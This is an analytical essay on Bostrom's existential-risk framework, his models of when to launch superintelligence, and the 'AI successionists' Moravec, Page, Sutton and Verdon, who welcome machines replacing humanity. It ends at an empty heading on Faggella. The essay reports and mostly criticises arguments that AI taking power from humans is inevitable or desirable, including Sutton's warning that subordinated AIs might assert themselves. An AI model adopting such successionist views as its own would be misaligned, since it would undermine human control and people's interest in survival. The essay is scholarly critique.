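Bostrom (2002) introduced the category of existential risk in *Existential Risks* and has used it ever since. An existential risk threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of this definition is unusual because such a catastrophe need not kill anyone. The Alignment Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Existential risk* lists some of Bostrom's classes of these risks. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, for instance through nuclear war or an unfriendly AI. In a "crunch", humanity survives but permanently loses its potential to keep enhancing itself, perhaps because it has run out of resources.

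Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe may include a future that most people would call a success, in which people keep a peaceful and comfortable society going for a million years with today's medicine but can never get beyond it. Whether it does depends on how much of what intelligent life could achieve is open only to posthumans, and Bostrom evidently thinks a great deal is. *The Future of Humanity* (2009) sorts the possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. The abstract of *Existential Risks* presents the whole subject as finding the pitfalls on the way from a human to a "posthuman" society, which people could fail to reach either by going extinct or by staying human for ever.

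The definition also doesn't mention the human species, so people replacing themselves with intelligent machines would not necessarily be a catastrophe. It might be one if the machines had far worse lives than humans do. The definition is therefore compatible with successionism but doesn't endorse it.

A critic who measures loss against the past would judge the million-year plateau very differently than Bostrom does. If everyone lived for ever among Heidegger's windmills and old wooden bridges, a critic who took that life as the standard would find nothing missing, while Bostrom would count nearly everything as lost. The nostalgia charge therefore fails against him in both its forms, since he neither longs for an earlier world nor uses one as his measure. The humanism charge has little basis either, because he treats human nature as a stage and cares about how well a being lives, whatever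 its species.

However, Feenberg's complaint about Heidegger's examples applies to Bostrom in reverse. Heidegger compared the old craft at its gentlest with the new industry at its most brutal, while Bostrom compares the present as it is with the future he hopes for. Historians can find out what life near the windmill was like, but nobody can check what posthuman life would be like, and readers who think that mortality gives a life its shape expect it to be much less attractive than Bostrom does. "Potential" can only mean the potential for something good, so people who disagree with Bostrom about what is good will also disagree about which futures are catastrophes.

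### A second of delay against a point of risk

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains 10¹³ stars. He estimates that a civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could use the energy of one star to run 10⁴² computer operations per second. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated people at any one time. If each lives for about a century, then each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ lives per second.

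Readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person can use Bostrom's lower estimate. If each star supported ten billion biological humans, a second of delay would still mean the loss of more than ten trillion lives. He says the exact numbers matter less than the fact that they are huge.

Bostrom puts reducing existential risk ahead of speed, despite this apparently overwhelming argument for haste, because a civilisation that destroys itself never settles space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts for years or decades. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

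A short calculation shows where a figure of that size comes from. Let *T* be the number of years for which a successful civilisation could use the stars, *p* the chance of success, and *d* a delay that raises this chance by one percentage point. The delay breaks even when

(*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*) = *pT*, so that *d* = 0.01*T* / (*p* + 0.01).

Since *p* + 0.01 cannot be more than 1, *d* is at least a hundredth of *T*. If *T* is a billion years, that makes at least 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a ten-year delay pays for itself if it lowers the risk by one part in a hundred million. Bostrom therefore tells utilitarians that reducing existential risk should be their first, second, third and fourth priority. (Later writers, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes, often use his title phrase for the loss from extinction, when he had meant the loss from delay.)

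The argument depends on two assumptions about value. The first is that additional good lives make the world better, and that the value of each doesn't shrink much as their number grows. The second is that a life doesn't count for much less because it comes later. Someone can accept both without being a utilitarian. But on a person-affecting view, merely possible people lose nothing by never existing, and Bostrom discusses this view in a separate section.

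Bostrom reasons that if nobody now alive will live to see the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person. That would be a terrible disaster, but comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. He then argues that a breakthrough against ageing might come in time, and that the record of technological forecasting is too poor for anyone to put the chance below about 1 per cent. If one did come, people now alive could gain perhaps billions of years of life with greatly expanded minds. He concludes that someone who cares about them has to weigh the risk that they die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe, and should lean towards speed. He did not take the argument further for more than two decades.

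### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could just as well claim "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die within decades. Superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing, so he regards both building it and not building it as dangerous.

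Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a bypass operation on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient will probably die within months. It might kill him, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. Whether he should have it, and when, depends on how risky it is, how good life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon will be available later. Bostrom rejects other writers' comparison with Russian roulette because a healthy person can simply decline to play.

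The analogy relies on the person-affecting premise. A patient who dies in a heart operation is survived by children and friends, whereas a superintelligence that kills everyone leaves no survivors and no later generations. On a person-affecting view, this difference adds nothing to the badness of the individual deaths, so a single patient can stand in for humanity. Bostrom explicitly adopts this view for the purposes of the paper and leaves the interests of possible future people to later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as digital minds with moral status.

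### How the 97 per cent arises

In the simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence today or never does. Let *L*₀ be the average number of years that people have left without superintelligence, *L*₁ the number they have left if the launch succeeds, and *x* the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × *L*₁ further years, and not launching gives them *L*₀. Launching raises life expectancy if

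(1 − *x*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀, which is the same as *x* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For *L*₁ he imagines medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, and at that constant rate the average person would live about another 1,400 years. The limit is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97.1 per cent. Below that, launching gives living people more years on average than never launching.

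The limit rises further, to 98.6 per cent, if each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, and to 99.7 per cent if each is ten times as good. It falls to a third if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life without improving its quality.

The formula is correct, but it places very little weight on humanity's survival. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, launching passes the test as long as 0.9 × *L*₁ exceeds 40, which requires success to give people only about four and a half extra years on average. Few people would accept that risk for that gain. Those who reject it must care about something besides the life expectancy of people now alive.

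### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The fuller models let people wait for a safer launch. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before the launch and one in 1,400 afterwards, and that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If *p*₀ is the risk today, *r* the rate at which it shrinks, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the death rates before and after, the best time to launch is

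*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if that comes out negative. The idea is that people should keep waiting for as long as the research saves them from more risk than they run by growing older. Rearranging the formula gives the risk at which they should stop waiting, (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, this is about 19 per cent. Someone facing a 20 per cent risk would wait eight months and someone facing 50 per cent would wait more than nine years, and both would then launch with almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

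Bostrom next adds three refinements cumulatively. The table shows the same two cases after each one, with research still removing a tenth of the risk each year.

| Model | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
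| Each extra year also adds less than the one before | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait here because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a launch might bring. The last refinement reflects the fact that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Long waits are best only when the risk starts high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research reduces the risk very quickly, a long wait is unnecessary, and if research doesn't reduce it at all, there is no point in waiting.

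The assumed death rate matters as much as any of these refinements. A rate of one in 40 gives the right average for the years people have left, but it puts too many of the deaths in the near future. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. In his model, 2.5 per cent die in the first year, so it overstates the harm of a short delay by a factor of about three. With the real death rate, the risk at which the formula favours ending the wait falls from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent (rising slowly as those now alive get older), and someone who starts at 20 per cent should wait for several years, not eight months. This doesn't change the 97 per cent limit, but it weakens the case for hurrying at moderate levels of risk.

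A further model divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term Bostrom uses more or less interchangeably with superintelligence, and the second lasts from then until its makers fully deploy it. He expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of the second phase, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for 3.6 months, then at 25 per cent for a year, then at 5 or 10 per cent for five years, and after that at 2 per cent.

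For many starting risks, the best pause is 3.6 months or 1.3 years, largely because Bostrom assumes that the rate of progress drops at exactly those points. The general lesson, which depends less on those figures, is that if a month of research achieves much more once the system exists, people should pause then rather than earlier. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20 per cent. If people could skip those five years, the best plan would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years with the finished system, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

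Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The harbor is the ability to build AGI, and berthing is its full deployment. He argues that developers should pause between the two to test the system and use the results to decide when to launch. In one of his scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years.

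Developing advanced AI quickly is much easier than pausing once it is within reach, though. Bostrom would prefer the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, but he admits that nobody clearly leads at present and that any lead amounts to a few months. He worries that a government moratorium could push the work into military programmes or become a permanent ban, which might be an existential catastrophe by his own definition. He suggests that the United States and China could temporarily suspend large training runs and let inspectors check compliance. Without some such arrangement, developers who follow his advice will reach advanced AI quickly and then be unable to pause.

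The best date also varies from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a launch and less time to wait for one, so giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier launch. Bostrom considers the view that a life is like a cup that is full after about 70 years, so further years add little. On that view people should wait much longer to launch. He rejects it because he thinks it confuses age with the pain and loneliness that now tend to come with age. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up no more than a month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. Yudkowsky likewise argues that the value of life has no age limit, and the study gives that argument some support. But it only tested whether people in their eighties want another year, which is little evidence that anyone would want another thousand.

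### The same hopes and the opposite advice

The two papers give opposite answers to the same choice. Suppose a launch today has an 11 per cent chance of killing everyone, and ten years of research would lower this to 10 per cent. By the 2003 paper's reasoning, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, so people should obviously wait. By the 2026 paper's reasoning, launching today gives each living person an average of 0.89 × 1,400, or 1,246, years. If they wait, they get an average of about nine years during the delay and then a 78 per cent chance of being alive for a launch worth 0.9 × 1,400 years, for a total of about 990. They should therefore launch today, and using the real death rate doesn't change that.

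Bostrom was as enthusiastic in 2003, when he looked forward to minds with vastly greater powers and lives of indefinite length, as he is in 2026, when he describes a future "teeming with marvels". But he counts different people's interests. If possible future people count, a delay loses a negligible share of an enormous future, while extinction loses all of it. If only living people count, many of the people the future was supposed to benefit would die during a delay. The two positions are consistent, since he had already said in 2003 that the person-affecting view favours speed.

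Bostrom's enthusiasm for technology is good evidence that his warnings do not come from a dislike of it. But someone with that enthusiasm could urge people either to slow down or to hurry, so it doesn't support either recommendation. A reader deciding whether to follow his advice has to judge the moral premise behind it.

Both premises lead to uncomfortable conclusions. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls Bostrom's later claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. By this calculation, the eight billion people now alive count for very little. Häggström had written in a 2016 book that he was very uneasy about politicians taking Bostrom's claim literally. He is even more uneasy about the person-affecting paper, in which the end of humanity is no worse than the deaths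 of everyone now alive.

### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Häggström greatly admires Bostrom, and the paper shocked him. He calls the sentence that limits its scope to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for acceleration and disown it when challenged. He argues that thinkers are responsible for what they choose to study first, and that the analysis Bostrom postponed may come too late. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of people on Earth, though not everyone, should agree before anyone takes such a step.

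In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made the related point that a real patient decides for himself whether to have an operation, whereas in the paper a planner who adds up years of life seems to decide for him. Bostrom replied that setting out the costs and benefits of surgery can help a patient choose, and that his analysis likewise leaves open who should decide about AI. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a heart patient can refuse surgery, while launching superintelligence would affect all eight billion people at once, including those who had refused.

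Kulveit, Häggström and others also pointed out that living people want more than extra years for themselves. They also want their children to do well and the world to go on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, suggested asking a politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived out a happy life. He was confident that any politician would call this a catastrophe, although on the paper's premise it is hardly even a loss. Someone replied with a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Neither Habryka's prediction nor the survey settles how much people would value humanity's future after thinking it over.

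Another commenter reran Bostrom's basic timing model with a modest weight on future generations. With a 20 per cent risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, the best launch date for living people is eight months away and gives them an expected 1,120 years or so each. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that, they would wait 11 years and could still expect about 1,008. The risk would by then be about 6 per cent, compared with about 19 per cent at eight months. The advice to hurry is therefore not robust, since anyone who cares even a little about humanity's future has reason to wait much longer.

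Bostrom answered these critics that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance" and was not claiming to endorse it all things considered. He offered it as one component of a more complicated view, or one party in a "moral parliament" in which several moral theories have votes. He said that a wish for the world to continue belongs in the separate analysis he had put off. He added that governments in practice come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible people, so the viewpoint of his earlier papers was even further from how governments behave. Working out what follows from a single premise is normal in philosophy, but Habryka replied that Bostrom doesn't keep to the conditional form, because he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only for people who accept the premise.

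Others asked who would receive the 1,400 years. One commenter noted that if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires did, the average would hardly move. It would rise by four to five hours, and the highest acceptable risk would drop from 97 per cent to about one in 80,000. Nobody showed that such an extreme outcome is likely, but Bostrom assumes the opposite extreme, in which everyone benefits, and places the question of who gains outside the paper's scope. He also treats death as the worst result, so his models leave out futures where a few people use AI to keep the rest in permanent servitude.

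One critic compared a launch that has a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone with a scheme that certainly kills 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Both have the same average life expectancy, so the simplest model ranks them equally. But anyone who cares about humanity's future should prefer the scheme, horrible as it is, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy goes up, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He also saw a moral difference between setting out to kill people and allowing technology to advance, which is real but not part of the calculation.

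The objection most relevant to transhumanism is that there may be other ways to live longer. "If nobody builds it, everyone dies" is true only if nothing else defeats ageing. Bostrom accepts that people could wait if medicine did so first. He calculates that if everyone expected ageing to slow by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay would lead to no more deaths than a delay of under ten years would now. But he never estimates how likely such a medical advance is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail. When commenters pressed him, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) would be a good reason for delay, but added that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He gave no numbers, so it remains unclear how much a reasonable estimate would weaken the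 case for haste.

### What waiting costs a transhumanist

Anyone who thinks ageing is a disaster that technology could end has to count the people who die during a pause. The older pessimists had no such deaths to count. When Ellul asked people not to do everything they were able to do, he did not think their restraint would deprive each of them of a thousand years of life. Bostrom's belief about ageing protects him from the charge of nostalgia, but it is also a standing reason to build a dangerous technology sooner.

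The commenters argued over whether delay harms anyone. One said that if regulators held up a cure for his cancer and he died, they would have harmed him. Another replied that he would only have missed a benefit, and contrasted a factory that gives someone cancer with an agency that turns down a research grant. The distinction makes no difference to the person who dies, but it does count against haste, because a launch that goes wrong kills people who would otherwise have lived, many of whom will never have agreed to the risk.

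Yudkowsky puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.5 per cent, which is above Bostrom's simplest limit, so even a person who counted only living people would refuse to launch. Soares's figure of more than 95 per cent could be above or below that limit. If life after a launch were ten times as good as life now, the limit would rise to 99.7 per cent, and on Yudkowsky's estimate the same person would prefer launching today to never launching. Neither man is choosing between today and never, and both can answer that extinction destroys far more than the remaining years of those now alive. But to say this, they must give up the person-affecting reading of "life is good", which made Yudkowsky's case of the girl on the railway track so persuasive. Transhumanists who count only the living have a reason to hurry, while those who count every possible life have a reason to wait but need a further reason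 to care whether those lives are human.

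## Moravec, Page, Sutton and Verdon: replacement by AI as inevitable and welcome

Hans Moravec, Larry Page, Richard Sutton and Guillaume Verdon accept outright that machines may take humanity's place, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom accept only on conditions. None of the four is chiefly an AI risk thinker, and the last three have complained about people who are. The journalist Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), calls people with such views "AI successionists". The four seem to see no good reason to care whether future lives are human, so they show where enthusiasm for technology can lead. They also think that something will replace humans whatever anyone does. Their arguments are weakest where they confuse whether replacement is inevitable with whether it would be good.

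### Children or scaffolding

Moravec is a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. The physicist Max Tegmark writes in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) inspired a whole generation of people who look forward to digital life. The "children" are intelligent machines, the offspring of human minds rather than bodies. In a 1989 article quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Moravec cheerfully predicts that the human race is in "its last century" and suggests how to help the process along.

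Moravec argues from evolution that genes "have finally outsmarted themselves". Genes have competed with one another for four billion years, and the competition eventually produced human brains, which can now build machines. These machines still need people to design and make them. Once they can manage their own design and construction, Moravec argues, they will no longer need human society, which he calls their "biological scaffolding".

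This is a reasonable account of how genes might lose out, since natural selection can't look ahead. But people aren't their genes, and already thwart them by using contraception, so the genes' loss doesn't settle whether people should be cheerful about it. Moravec's cheerfulness seems to depend on the word "children". Parents accept that their children will outlive and perhaps outdo them because they love the children and have brought them up, and because they expect to die of old age and not at the children's hands. Some of this might turn out to be true of machines, but calling them children doesn't make it true. The scaffolding image is also much colder than that of children, who often look after their parents, because builders take scaffolding down once the building can stand without it.

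### A quarrel in Napa Valley

The evidence for Page's views comes mostly from other people's accounts of one argument. Tegmark, who was there, gives the fullest. On 18 July 2015, at a party that Elon Musk and his wife gave in California, Page and Musk debated the future of AI into the early hours. Page argued that cosmic evolution leads naturally to digital life, that people should welcome this, and that life can spread through the galaxy only in digital form. He thought the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. His main worries were that fear of AI would delay digital life, or that the military would take AI over. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused him of being "specieist". Speciesism, in the usual spelling, means giving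 a being's interests less weight only because of its species, and the accusation is analogous to one of racism.

Other accounts agree about the insult. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times report, drew on interviews with two of the guests. Musk repeated the story in court in April 2026, while suing OpenAI for betraying its founding mission. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as telling the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist. The accounts disagree about the date. According to Fortune (2023), Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the argument at a birthday party in 2013. Tegmark is probably the best witness, because he published early, gives an exact date and plainly likes Page. He isn't neutral, though, since Musk had pledged that January to fund his institute's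 research programme. Musk had more to gain, because his story makes the founding of OpenAI a defence of humanity.

The accounts also differ about what Page believed. In the New York Times version, he said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best won. People who merge with machines take part in the future, as many transhumanists hope to, but people who compete with machines and lose may not. A bacterium that kills its patient has also won a competition for resources, so winning shows only that the winner is good at getting them.

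As Tegmark explains it, the accusation is about treating life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon. That would be a prejudice, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom would reject it too. But Musk was asking what digital minds would do, and he could have asked the same about an invading human army. In his testimony, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports it, Musk said Page objected to him putting humanity's survival above AI's. Someone can do that without thinking AI inferior, much as a father can rescue his own child first without thinking other children are worth less.

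The analogy with racism also needs a victim whose interests someone is ignoring. If digital minds feel nothing, they may have no interests for Musk to neglect, and a galaxy full of them might contain no one who enjoys existing. Consciousness therefore matters to whether AI should replace humans, though Tegmark recalls that Page had dismissed it as a red herring earlier that evening. Tegmark says much the same about consciousness when the topic is danger, since a driverless car does equal damage whether or not it feels anything.

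Page is confident that free digital minds would turn out well, much as the young Yudkowsky was. But Yudkowsky at least had an argument for it, which he gave up when he found the mistake. Tegmark writes that Musk pressed Page for his reasons, but he doesn't record a reply from Page.

### Dust, stars, life and design

Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the 2024 Turing Award. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable, and he gave four reasons. With the conclusion he draws elsewhere, the whole argument goes like this:

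1. No government or organisation dominates the world, and people do not agree about how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.
5. So power will pass to AI, or to humans whom AI has augmented.
6. This is the next great stage in the development of the universe.
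7. People should embrace an inevitable next stage in the development of the universe.
8. So people should embrace succession.

Premise 6 comes from Sutton's history of the universe, which has four ages. Dust collapsed into stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. He calls plants, animals and humans "replicators" because they can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for instance, can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. In the age of design, people will understand the minds they make and so be able to change them at will. Those minds will design others, and eventually nothing may need to replicate.

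Most AI risk thinkers would readily grant premise 3. Premise 1 is true but weaker than it looks, because governments can stop one particular thing without agreeing about how to run the world. In 1987, countries that agreed on little else began to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A halt to AI would be much harder to arrange, though not impossible, because anyone who cheated could gain far more.

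Premise 4 describes relations between humans and chimpanzees better than relations among humans, since the cleverest people do not rule the rest. The larger gap in intelligence between the species may explain this, and superintelligence would also create a large gap, so Sutton could well be right. Even then, his conclusion allows power to pass to either AI or augmented humans. If it passes to augmented humans, AI has not replaced humanity, and transhumanists have got what they wanted. The conclusion also includes no date, so someone could accept the first five steps and still support a 50-year halt, as long as it eventually ended.

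Sutton's contrast between replication and design doesn't fit his own field very well. In reinforcement learning, programmers choose the reward and the learning method, but nobody tells the program what to do, so what it learns is closer to the result of an upbringing. Sutton could say that researchers will come to understand the results too, as premise 2 predicts. But they can build such minds before they understand them, so the age of design might start with minds that are as opaque to their makers as children are to their parents.

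### From what is coming to what people should do

Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, goes from premise 6 to the conclusion in one sentence. He writes that if AI is the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, then "it should be embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He doesn't state premise 7, and it is hard to see why anyone should accept it, since the sun will burn out and everyone now alive may die, and neither fact is a reason for pride.

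Sutton might reply that there is no sense in fighting what nobody can prevent. That is a reasonable argument for staying calm, but not for helping. Help makes no difference if succession will arrive at the same time and in the same way whatever people do. If help can bring it sooner or make it kinder, the date and the manner are not inevitable, and people need a reason other than inevitability for wanting it sooner. Moravec's wish to help the process along and Page's worry about delay both assume that people can affect the timing.

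Sutton does offer Patel other reasons. He considers the state of the world "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel answered that a Russian tired of the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. Sutton also thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or see them as alien and be horrified. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that people would hardly hand over power calmly if they learned that the next generation would be Nazis. Patel is right that kinship doesn't settle whether to welcome AI successors. Parents care what their children will be like, and Patel wanted people to take similar care to give AIs robust values.

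Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone could agree on. But he accepted that parents can teach general principles, and he added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This last point is a large concession, because Truthdig quotes him as saying elsewhere that AIs might "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. If change must be voluntary, people can refuse it, so they are entitled to resist succession. Voluntary change also conflicts with Premise 4, which describes power going to the most intelligent whether or not anyone else agrees.

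Sutton's hope that humans and AIs can coexist further moderates his position. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 session in Toronto at which he proposed treating some AIs (not self-driving cars) more like citizens than tools. He thought they could live peacefully with humans despite having different goals, as humans do with one another. He considered it wrong to keep powerful AIs as slaves and warned that AIs in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as humanity's successors. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said in Singapore that year that cooperation was "the source of all that is good in the world" and argued that people should build a world in which AIs find it natural to cooperate.

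This is the most attractive part of Sutton's view, and it doesn't require anyone to accept extinction. But people with different goals live together partly because nobody is strong enough to do without everyone else. Sutton evidently sees the difficulty, since in his slides for *Creating Human-level AI* he lists "Sharing power" as "the hard problem". If AIs share power with humans indefinitely, premise 4 is too strong. Otherwise, humans will depend on the goodwill of beings whose values Sutton is reluctant to specify.

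The four ages also seem to imply that humanity's role is to design its successors, since humans are far better designers than any other animal and the most impressive thing they could design is another designer. But being uniquely able to do something doesn't make it a duty, as humans are also the only animals that can build nuclear weapons. Aristotle did argue that the human good lies in the activity that sets humans apart, which he took to be reasoning. He concluded, though, that people should reason well, not that they should make something else to reason for them. If that activity were design, the same argument would imply that people should go on designing.

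### The will of the universe

Verdon is a physicist who posts online as Beff Jezos. Under that name he introduced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in a tweet in May 2022, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, tried to derive the movement's aims from thermodynamics. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself to absorb energy from its surroundings. In their version, the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy, roughly energy too spread out to do any work. Life does this well, and intelligence helps it find more energy. They treat companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, which capitalism directs to the useful ones. They conclude that the universe is heading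 for bigger and smarter civilisations, and e/acc aims to follow this "will of the universe" by speeding up the process. According to the notes, e/acc differs from transhumanism in having "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

One of the results they rely on, due to the physicist Gavin Crooks, compares how likely a process is to run forwards and backwards:

*P*(forwards) / *P*(backwards) = *e*^(Δ*S*/*k*),

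where Δ*S* is the entropy that the process produces and *k* is a constant. Because the right-hand side grows exponentially, a process that produces a lot of entropy almost never runs in reverse. Cups break but don't reassemble themselves. The formula compares a process with its own reversal, however, and not one possible future with another. It cannot by itself show that a civilisation of machines is more likely than a human one, or that either will arrive soon.

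The notes also change the goal, from turning energy into entropy, which they first describe the universe as favouring, to turning energy into "utility", which civilisations are doing by the time the notes introduce the universe's will. Physics defines entropy, but what counts as useful depends on what someone wants. If the goal had remained entropy, the argument would support whatever uses up energy fastest, including a forest fire. A reader's comment below the notes tells a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body's nutrients return to the soil. The physics in the notes doesn't explain what is wrong with the doctor's reasoning.

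Their case for markets is better. They argue that planners work with crude models of a chaotic world, and that a mistake at the top spreads to everyone below, so society should keep many experiments going. They support this with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness improves faster when fitness varies more. But fitness here means leaving more descendants, not living better. A single AI that won the whole competition would also end the variety favored in the notes.

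The notes also argue that human intelligence would never have emerged if earlier species had feared "evolutionary forks". But both branches of a fork can survive. Some fish moved onto land, and those that stayed in the sea also left many descendants. The comparison supports letting AI develop alongside humanity better than it supports replacing humanity with AI.

Verdon wants the successors to be conscious. He has written that he is working on transferring "the light of consciousness to inorganic matter", and an e/acc newsletter that Truthdig quotes calls flourishing consciousness good whether or not it is human. This is experiential successionism, so it fails if the machines have no experiences. The notes dismiss this worry by claiming unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. But selection acts on what a mind does. If an unconscious mind could do the same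 things just as efficiently, it would be at no disadvantage, and the notes give no reason to think it couldn't.

Other supporters of e/acc deny that they want to replace anyone. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, says it means more humans as well as more AIs, and another issue of the newsletter declares, "We are humans, and we love humans." Truthdig suspects that such statements are marketing, but it is at least as likely that the movement has no single doctrine, since the notes attribute "post-humanist" views only to parts of it, including Verdon. On a podcast, he described loyalty to "team human" as an extension of people's genetic preference for family and tribe, and remarked that a team has no guarantee of winning. That is true, but the risk of losing doesn't give humans a reason to stop trying.

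### Ellul's forecast, welcomed

Opponents of these four look for a motive other than nostalgia. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that thinking about AI risk is painful, and that people can relieve the pain by coming to see replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may explain why the idea spreads, but it doesn't refute the idea any more than the charge of nostalgia refuted Ellul.

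The humanism charge is harder for them to rebut. They do not rank humans above what humans make, but Sutton and Verdon do rank beings by intelligence. Sutton describes intelligence to Patel as an "essential part of humanness", so he keeps the idea of a human essence and denies only that it has to stay in humans. Classical humanists thought that reason made humans superior to animals, and by the same standard a superintelligence is superior to humans. Someone who doubts that intelligence measures a being's worth can object to both rankings.

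Their claims about inevitability closely resemble Ellul's account of technique, in which the more efficient method always wins. In Verdon's notes, organisms that capture energy better win, intelligence helps them capture more, and attempts at control from above are bound to fail in the long run. According to the e/acc manifesto, which Santiago Cortés quotes in *E/acc rising*, the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". Both Ellul and Verdon describe a process that drives itself, which Ellul feared and Verdon celebrates.

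Ellul was in one respect less deterministic than Moravec, Page, Sutton and Verdon, since his forecast held only if people failed to assert themselves. Such a warning succeeds if people act on it and the forecast turns out wrong. The other four offer their forecasts as reasons not to resist, and if enough people believe them, nobody will attempt the coordination that could have proved them wrong. Loving technology doesn't correct this mistake and may even make it easier to overlook, because people rarely look for a way out of a future they want.

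Sutton's political advice suggests that he doesn't think succession is entirely certain. He lists humanity's lack of a common authority among his reasons for calling it inevitable, but in Singapore he urged people to "resist the calls for centralised control", which would be unnecessary if such control were impossible. At the Toronto session, he and the other speakers agreed that technological progress often looks inevitable, but that history contains unforeseen downturns and individual decisions can matter.

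## Daniel Faggella's Worthy Successor and its critics

Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur, runs the market research firm Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research and hosts *The Trajectory*, a podcast about what should come after humanity. Like Moravec and Verdon, he would welcome machines replacing humanity. But he thinks it matters greatly which machines do so, and that the wrong ones could waste all of life's potential.

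### What would make a successor worthy

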